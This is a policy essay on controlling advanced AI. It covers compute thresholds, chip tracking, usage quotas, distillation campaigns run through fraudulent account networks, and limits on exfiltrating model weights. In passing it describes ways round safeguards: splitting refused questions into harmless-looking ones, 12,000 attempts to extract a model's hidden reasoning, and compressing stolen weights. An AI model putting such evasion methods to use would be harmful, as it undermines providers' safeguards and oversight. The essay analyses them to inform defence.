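Rahman modelled the training of large AI models and found in May 2026 that developers could exceed the training-compute thresholds by splitting their hardware into groups that each fall below the registration limit. The estimated hardware cost was $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. All three figures are extrapolations, because the largest real training run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the highest figure is especially uncertain. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the finding carries some extra weight because it exposes a weakness in the institute's own proposal.

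A developer subject only to the European or Californian law has little reason to hide its hardware, because testing and reporting cost much less. A ban gives a developer who wants a model above the ceiling more reason to hide hardware, because there is no legal way to build one.

Registries that track chips from the factory would make hidden training harder, because a developer that splits its hardware needs more chips in total. Registries are practical for new chips because inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could record almost all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Chips that can report their own location would also help, but most existing chips can't do so securely.

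Existing chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but around a million would remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Satellite searches work only for large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. One classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite identified every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The smallest sites that can be reliably found by satellite are therefore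 about 600 times the registration threshold.

This gap may matter more than splitting. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s in one building would reach the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, so a developer who already had that many unregistered chips would not need to divide them among many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as thresholds drop. They caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

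The registration threshold counts memory because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A group of them could stay below a limit on speed and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. Rahman estimates that adding the memory limit raises the cost of training a banned model of 10^25 FLOP by about 50% and requires about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. Evasion would still be possible, but investigators would have more sites to find and more people to question.

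Whistleblowers become more useful as an operation grows, because more people buy, install and repair the chips, and any of them may report it. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US financial regulator, the SEC, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman rates such programmes as highly effective against private developers but not against governments, because a state can limit knowledge of a project to people who have strong reasons to keep quiet.

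Inspections at short notice could reach some of those projects. The United States and Russia used them to check each other's nuclear forces, under a treaty that allowed each side up to 18 a year. A single discovery could lead investigators to an operation's other sites through its staff, purchases and records. But inspectors first need a reason to visit a particular building. They could look for suspicious patterns in what organisations buy, which Rahman compares to the way investigators find people who split cash deposits to avoid bank reports. A registry, whistleblowers and financial records would all provide such leads, so inspections are much more useful when combined with them.

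### Costs to research and liberty

A low ceiling would affect many people, unlike the legal triggers. A university department could own three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, which would exceed the registration threshold if they were in the same building. The department might have to move the chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because many researchers already rent chips in distant data centres. The monitoring threshold would be a greater burden. A European laboratory that wanted to train a model for three weeks on such equipment would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse.

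The research ban goes further still, because it restricts what people may investigate and publish. Scher and colleagues recognise that such bans are normally a bad idea, but defend this one by arguing that a limit on computation alone fails if algorithms keep improving. The arithmetic for 16 H100s supports their argument. They expect the ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, whom governments would monitor partly through interviews and intelligence gathering. But the boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Officials would therefore have to judge many projects whose purpose is harmless.

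Opponents also fear that governments would abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues concede that central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers could serve an authoritarian state. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built and controlled a superhuman AI could give one to ten people unprecedented power. This reply depends on such an AI being possible fairly soon. For someone who doubts that, the agreement would definitely restrict freedom in order to prevent something unlikely to happen.

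Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful advances in AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing trade secrets to inspectors. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. The argument is strong if the 10% is roughly right and the agreement would remove most of the risk. But the 10% is based on expert opinion, which varies widely, and Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent secret projects.

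Enforcement would become more intrusive as the thresholds fell. Scher and colleagues warn that, if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to ban research that improves the algorithms now, while enforcement still involves data centres and a limited number of specialists. Critics can accept the same forecast and conclude instead that governments should put more effort into measures that do not depend on controlling computation, such as screening DNA orders and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues support defensive measures but doubt they would be enough, because some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

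## Usage quotas on hosted AI models

The legal thresholds on training compute do not cover inference, so companies that host their own models mostly decide for themselves how much each customer may use them and for what purposes.

### What a provider can limit

The most common quota is a rate limit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sorts its API customers into tiers. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer in the Build tier may send GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, up to 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute. Both limits apply, so a customer whose exchanges use 10,000 tokens each reaches the token limit after 100 requests.

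Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately for each class of model. It also caps spending in each tier, according to its *Rate limits*. Both companies raise a customer's limits over time. OpenAI moves customers up automatically as they send more requests and spend more, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also assigns tiers automatically, but customers can't move up by making a deposit or purchase.

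Most of these limits exist to protect capacity. OpenAI says it uses them to share the service fairly among customers and keep its servers from overloading. Anthropic announced higher usage limits together with a deal for more computing capacity from SpaceX, which makes sense if the old limits reflected a shortage of chips. Limits set for this purpose are not based on how much use would be dangerous. A limit of one million tokens a minute, for example, allows 1.44 billion tokens a day.

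A few limits have a safety purpose. New Anthropic customers may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which rise as the customer builds a history. Anthropic describes this tier as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so colleagues share one allowance, but someone who registers ten organisations under different names gets ten allowances.

Providers can also refuse to serve whole regions or reserve some features for approved customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security.

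### Which misuse needs volume

Distillation requires collecting a great many of another model's outputs, and some fraud also needs high volume. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. A quota of 10,000 messages a day for the whole studio would have stopped 94% of them. But the studio used many accounts, and each invented person sent only about 36 messages a day, which is not unusual for a talkative real user.

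Propaganda takes far fewer requests. A man in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false news stories for livestreams. His program requested 15 headlines and three stories at a time, so he needed only about 100 batches, which he spread over 29 accounts. One text can reach any number of readers, so audience size is a poor guide to the number of requests.

Usage quotas might offer partial protection against automated cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test in which AI agents try to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The standard test allows each agent 300 turns. When OpenAI raised the limit to 600, the gap between the two models it was comparing narrowed, so extra turns can partly make up for a weaker model. A quota might therefore slow down someone attacking thousands of systems. It would hardly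 affect someone attacking a single system, because a limit low enough to stop them, such as a few hundred requests, would also stop ordinary programmers.

A person who wants help with a weapon may need only a few answers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, adds that such a person can split a question the model would refuse into several that look ordinary. Counting requests would not reveal this splitting by content. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few could have served either medicine or weapons.

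Quotas can still help when someone has to try many times to get past a safeguard. One AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to test different ways of extracting its protected reasoning, and a few worked. As with split purchases, the chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 attempts and about 70% with 12,000. A limit on refused requests would be more useful here than a limit on all requests, since honest customers rarely have many refusals in a row.

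### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes to them over 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning, grading answers |
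| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer use. Outsiders cannot check the records behind these attributions.

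The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16,000,000 ÷ 24,000). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Over 60 days, 670 exchanges would be about 11 a day. OpenAI's limits differ from Anthropic's, but a customer in OpenAI's Build tier could complete 670 exchanges of 10,000 tokens each in about seven minutes.

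A per-account limit would have to be extremely low to restrict such a campaign. With the same number of accounts, halving the February total would require a limit of fewer than six exchanges a day, which would make the service useless to most paying customers. The developers could also have offset that limit by doubling their accounts. Usage per account varied, since Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If it had 1,000, each would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges, or just under 60 a day over 60 days, and the average would be higher with fewer accounts.

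Later campaigns show the same pattern. The first row below comes from an accusation Anthropic made in June, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported. The other rows come from Anthropic's September figures. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is another Chinese AI developer, and Xiaomi is best known for its phones.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
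|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Zhipu, part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent only about one request every 100 seconds.

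### Resellers and linked accounts

Developers that cannot legally open accounts buy access from resellers, which run large networks of accounts under false or stolen identities. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Illegal methamphetamine producers similarly recruited people to buy cold tablets, but a reseller does not need a real person for each purchase.

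Anthropic can detect such networks by finding links between their accounts. The DeepSeek accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Tens of thousands of requests targeting the same narrow skill look suspicious together, although any one of them could come from an honest data analyst. Once a provider knows that the accounts are connected, it can apply one quota to their combined use or ban them all.

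Limits and bans also raise the cost of each exchange:

added cost per exchange = cost of an account ÷ exchanges before it stops working

Suppose a fraudulent account costs $10. If it lasts for 670 exchanges, it adds about 1.5 cents to the cost of each, and 16 million exchanges require about $240,000 worth of accounts. If the provider bans it after 67, the added cost is about 15 cents per exchange and the total is about $2.4 million. Identity checks raise the price of an account, and faster detection reduces the number of exchanges it provides. A total of $2.4 million might deter a small company, though a large one might still pay it.

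Some developers get around usage quotas by collecting other people's conversations with a model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, probably to collect such records. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them and kept the answers for training. Because these requests came from customers' ordinary work, they lacked the repetitive pattern that reveals a distillation campaign. Some contained passwords and other confidential data.

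### Other companies' claims and the replies

OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It claimed that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect outputs from American models for distillation and had used intermediaries to get around its access restrictions. That month, Google also reported attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The accusations are more credible because three companies independently described the same behaviour, although all three compete with the developers they accuse.

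DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment from Fox News when it published the February accusations. The Chinese government has rejected the American claims. It threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

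Many people online had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. It is fair to question Anthropic's consistency, but that does not affect whether the campaigns took place.

### How much the exchanges help a model

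*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written for Interconnects by a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responds to the February accusations. It argues that the alleged distillation probably had a modest effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely be enough for a substantial experiment. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges were more significant. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens together, compared with about 20 billion in a set of example answers that Olmo 3's developers used for a similar purpose.

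But training on many outputs does not guarantee a better model. Interconnects mentions cases where training on a stronger model's answers made the weaker model worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, so a developer still needs a lot of its own computing power. The article concludes that distillation can greatly improve particular skills but is not a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' overall progress.

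Anthropic disagrees. Klein called the gain "meaningful" and "substantial" but conceded that the company could not quantify it precisely. Anthropic later said that its own experiments had produced significant improvements in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion and has long supported export controls on chips, which it says distillation undermines.

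In September, Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February figure that the Interconnects article dismissed. It attributed another 151 million between May and July to Alibaba. Not all of these were training examples, since some developers also used Claude to write software, grade answers or serve their own customers. Still, it is now much harder to argue that the volumes are too small to matter, though the argument that volume is a poor guide to improvement remains sound.

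### Defences since February

Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who cannot. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups. Resellers had exploited these accounts most often, apparently by pretending to belong to those groups.

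Other measures make each exchange less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and newer models limit how new API customers can alter earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the company's latest methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

If Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day fell by 90%, the remaining 300,000 a day would match the whole February total in under two months. If it fell by 99%, this would take about a year and a half. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic measured the amount of reasoning text extracted, not the number of exchanges. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no independent auditor has confirmed Anthropic's reported reduction, which covers only its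 own service.

Strong defences at one company can push distillers to a competitor. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. It gave up because of the safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose protections its employees considered weaker.

The defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If this is a share of legitimate requests, a million of them could still produce up to 1,000 false alarms. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers blocked by mistake may have to pay too. Anthropic also loses money, because it has turned away paid use amounting to trillions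 of tokens, according to KultureGeek, which gives no exact sum.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This is a step towards aggregating usage across providers. A tip from OpenAI about a different kind of misuse helped Anthropic find and remove an account that was producing fake political posts in Kenya. But the companies share warning signs rather than a complete customer register, so a buyer who looks ordinary to each of them may still escape notice.

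### Bills and sanctions

The Trump administration promised in April 2026 to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, as NPR's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reports. That month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them. It would also encourage a government-supported centre for sharing information.

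In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill. The government could act without the bill by adding developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. As of mid-October, it had not listed any developers for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

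Just Security argues that technical defences alone cannot deter distillation, because developers gain a lot if they succeed and lose almost nothing if they fail. The article proposes starting with the Entity List, then penalising resellers and the individuals responsible, and finally barring the developers from most business with Americans. It acknowledges that the Chinese government could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

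Zhipu's case is a reason for caution about the first step. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 over its work for the Chinese military, and Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude in June 2026. The case shows that a listed company can still get accounts through resellers, a problem that the proposal to penalise resellers addresses more directly. It does not prove that listing a company for distillation would fail, because Zhipu was listed for a different reason.

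### Access for vetted customers

A provider can limit who may use a dangerous feature instead of how much everyone may use it. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy. That rating means Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

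When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it gave different customers different abilities. According to Fortune (2026), approved members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, could use the model for common defensive tasks. OpenAI blocked more dangerous functions, such as creating exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but planned to let trusted Daybreak members do more later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber abilities.

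These restrictions work separately from the rate limits. A Build customer may send Astra 5,000 requests a minute, but the model is supposed to refuse even one request for an exploit. Refusal can keep a user from getting a single dangerous answer that a quota would allow, provided that the model detects the request and the user cannot get the same answer from a downloadable model.

Some evidence suggests that vetting also hinders distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. In April it had limited Mythos to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). Unusual use is easier to notice among so few customers, and each has a reputation to lose. But resellers already use login details stolen from legitimate companies, and an approved organisation's details would be especially valuable to them.

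Anthropic argues that advanced help with biology should also be limited to programmes for trusted users. Its filters check the content of a request, but someone developing a medicine can ask the same question about a new compound as someone developing a poison, so a filter strict enough to block the poison developer also blocks the medicine developer.

### The cost of vetting

Customers have already complained about restrictions on cybersecurity features. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders found that leading models often refused their requests. OpenAI responded in August by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of an earlier model. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the gradual release of OpenAI's Astra model caused more frustration and that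 chief executive Sam Altman apologised.

Vetting tends to favour large organisations, because they are easier to identify and have staff to handle applications. A small company or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need access more. OpenAI has offered $10 million in API grants to vetted security organisations, which lowers their cost of using the models but does not help anyone who cannot get approval.

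Wybitul proposes stricter checks on users who request riskier answers. Most answers would stay open to everyone. Moderately risky ones would require proof of identity, and the riskiest would require an existing professional certificate, such as a permit to work with dangerous pathogens. A provider could begin by offering verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Honest users would then keep the access they have now, and some would gain more.

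The direct cost could be small, since Wybitul puts an identity check at under $2 per user. If a provider required verification for every question about pathogens, which is stricter than the proposal, about 0.85% of all requests would be affected, though biologists would meet the requirement constantly. The fee would not deter a large distillation campaign, because checking 24,000 accounts would cost less than $48,000, but finding that many identities that pass would be a real obstacle.

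Nobody has tested the whole system. It depends on software to categorize answers correctly, and mistakes would block harmless questions or let dangerous ones through. The system would also link people's names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance or leaks. Wybitul suggests clear privacy policies and monitoring methods that reveal as little as possible about individuals.

For researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates, Wybitul recommends working with regional authorities and, in the meantime, having staff review applications by hand. Neither measure would help a civilian scientist in China who wants to use Claude, because Anthropic excludes the whole country regardless of what an individual can prove.

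## Limits on copying and releasing model weights

A limit on cold tablets works because people use them up and have to buy more. A cap on copies of model weights per person would achieve nothing, because anyone with one complete copy can use it indefinitely and make more for little more than the cost of storage.

A developer also cannot take a copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Published models spread much further. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* counts 151,448 models on the sharing site Hugging Face derived from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family.

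A quantity limit can therefore work only before the first copy leaves the developer, or on the hardware that people need to run it.

### Slowing the first copy

The weights of a leading model make a very large file, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. The time needed to copy a model out is:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ (8 × bytes per second)

The table applies this to a model with one trillion weights.

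| Bits per weight | File size | At 100 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 10 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |

A slower connection gives the company more time to notice the theft of its weights. If its security team has a 5% chance of spotting the theft on any given day, the chance of spotting it is 26% within six days and 46% within 12.

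Storing each weight in fewer bits shrinks the file, which weakens a limit on copying. Developers routinely do this to save memory, at some loss of accuracy. RAND warns that 4-bit versions still perform decently, so a company should set its limit as if a thief would take only four bits per weight. Part of a model may also be dangerous, and RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that smaller files could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

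### What RAND and Anthropic propose

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security. The third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and the fourth should stop most operations by state-backed hackers.

At the third level, only about 20 people could make full copies of the weights, and several people would have to approve each copy. Researchers could run their own programs on the weights in a secure environment that lets out, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size a year. At the fourth level, hardware such as low-capacity cables would limit total outflow across all connections to perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year. RAND recommends more research before settling on that figure.

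RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could be allowed 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. If all 50 accounts used their full allowance, they would together receive 500 GB in ten months, enough for a complete model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each. Individual allowances are therefore safe only if the company also limits the total, as with any purchase that buyers can split among themselves.

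When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Security software can also block unusual traffic. The announcement gives no figure for the limits. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data left its systems and why, which also made it better at detecting intruders.

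METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies, though a company can make such a commitment without limiting outbound data. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly RAND's third level. If that is right, they can resist criminals but not a determined government.

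### Why the limit cannot be very low

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well the limits work depends largely on how many people use the model, because the model's answers to them have to leave by the same route as stolen weights would.

Suppose 100 million people each receive 2,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token. The service would then send out 800 GB a day, or about 9 MB/s, which is more than the 500 GB size of a 4-bit trillion-weight model. RAND's example limit of 5% of the model a year would allow 25 GB, which the service would send in 45 minutes.

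Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes compressing the answers. The company would run copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, inside and outside the protected data centre. The weaker model would predict most of the text, and the protected computers would send only corrections. In an optimistic case, each token would take a tenth of a bit. The service in the example would then send 2.5 GB a day, 320 times less than without compression, but would still use up RAND's yearly allowance in ten days.

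The author, who is not a security expert, gives a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals weights without physically entering the data centre, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. These are one person's guesses, but they fit the arithmetic, since a low limit seems impractical for a popular service but a moderate one still slows a thief down.

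A model with few users is much easier to protect. If 10,000 people each received 20,000 tokens a day, the uncompressed answers would total about 0.8 GB a day. Even a thief who used all of that daily volume would need more than 20 months to copy 500 GB. A company that restricts a dangerous model to approved customers can therefore set a much stricter limit on outbound data.

### Other ways out

A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies theft through a model's ordinary answers and excludes theft through a developer's laptop or the removal of a storage device. A company has to guard against all of these. RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few central places, because strong protection for one copy is of no use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

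Model weights may also be stored at sites that belong to other companies. Anthropic has promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that this promise must also cover such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are Anthropic's cloud partners. The policy quoted in the post does not cover sophisticated insiders, although network limits do the least to hinder an insider with physical access.

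Redwood Research notes that someone who has broken into a data centre could run the model there without supervision instead of copying it. This is less harmful than theft because the company can stop it. A bandwidth limit would not have prevented the simpler failure described in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release in April 2026.

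A bandwidth limit also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build a model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a person can learn some valuable techniques from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. That person would still have to pay to train a model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

### Hardware for running a copy

Weights are useless without chips that have enough memory to run them. An H100 holds 80 GB, so a trillion-weight model needs at least seven H100s at 4 bits or 13 at 8 bits, plus some memory for the text it is processing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would require registration at 16 H100s, a threshold designed to slow training. Both numbers fall below it. A threshold low enough to prevent one person from running a stolen model would cover many ordinary office and university servers.

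Limits on hardware would not be enough to control smaller models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models run on personal devices. Hardware limits still restrict how many copies someone can run at once, which matters for large-scale fraud or hacking but hardly at all for a person who needs only a few answers.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) mentions the idea of models that run only on specific hardware, so that a leaked copy would be hard to use elsewhere. It places this idea in its lowest readiness category, for technologies without a working prototype.

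### Export licences for weights

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, best known for its country quotas on chips, also required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted open-weight models, because a licence cannot control a file that anyone can already download. The exemption also meant that a company could publish its weights to the whole world without permission, even if it needed permission to send them to one foreign data centre. Few companies would have exploited this, since publishing the weights would give away the product.

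The threshold was so high that even GPT-5 fell below it, by Epoch AI's estimate. The government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply and has since rescinded it, so nobody knows how well the licences would have worked.

In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against a leading AI company with little or no justification, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the export-control directive as part of a shift towards treating access to advanced models as a matter of national security. By July the government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

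Fable 5 is a hosted model, so those restrictions affected who could use it rather than who could hold a copy. They also had no published threshold, which prevents developers from designing models to fall just below the limit but also from knowing in advance whether a release will be allowed. The Cato Institute fears that officials could use such discretion against companies whose models they consider politically biased.

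Restrictions on publishing weights could also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Deciding which releases to restrict

Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to limit the open release of models with high-risk capabilities, and see no technological obstacle to such a policy. The difficulty is deciding which models to cover. A rule could define them by training compute, size or test results.

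Limits based on training compute and limits based on model size can block different models. A ban on publishing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have blocked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and allowed DeepSeek's V3. A ban on publishing models with more than 500 billion parameters would have done the reverse, because V3 has 671 billion parameters and Llama has 405 billion. Raising the compute limit to 10^26 FLOP would have allowed both.

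The European AI Act already exempts open-source models from some duties, but not larger models that pose a systemic risk. A developer that meets the extra duties may still publish such a model.

Size is an especially poor guide to the danger of specialised biological models. A general chatbot needs many parameters because it has to handle subjects such as programming and history in dozens of languages, while a model that predicts the properties of molecules does not. The drug-discovery model that listed thousands of toxic molecules ran on a 2015 laptop. A specialised model with 100 million parameters would be one ten-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter chatbot and take up 200 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Any size limit low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of harmless models. Limits on outbound data would not stop its theft either, because 200 MB takes less than four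 minutes to copy at 1 MB/s. RAND acknowledges that such limits may become untenable if much smaller models turn out to be dangerous.

Tests of what a model can do address the danger more directly. However, the tester of an open model has to judge what people could make it do after further training, with software that may not exist yet, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if the tester was wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring models that reach a certain capability to be certified as having particular safety properties. Xataka objects that a closed developer can meet this requirement because it controls every copy, while anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. The requirement would favour closed developers such as Anthropic, but open models do differ from closed ones in this way, and certification that did not account for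 this difference would be of little use.

### The case for open release

Open weights let independent researchers study how a model works, repeat each other's experiments on an unchanging version and look for faults without the developer's permission. Developers of open-weight models often keep the code and training data private, which limits this scrutiny. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the code and data.

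The second argument is competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Xataka reports that output from DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 150 times less than output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models are not equally capable, so the price gap overstates the saving, but it is large enough to matter to a small business or a university.

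Customers who run their own copy also depend less on a few companies and governments. Anthropic refuses to serve users in China, and the American government temporarily restricted Fable 5, but neither can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. The French developer Mistral markets its open models partly by promising this independence.

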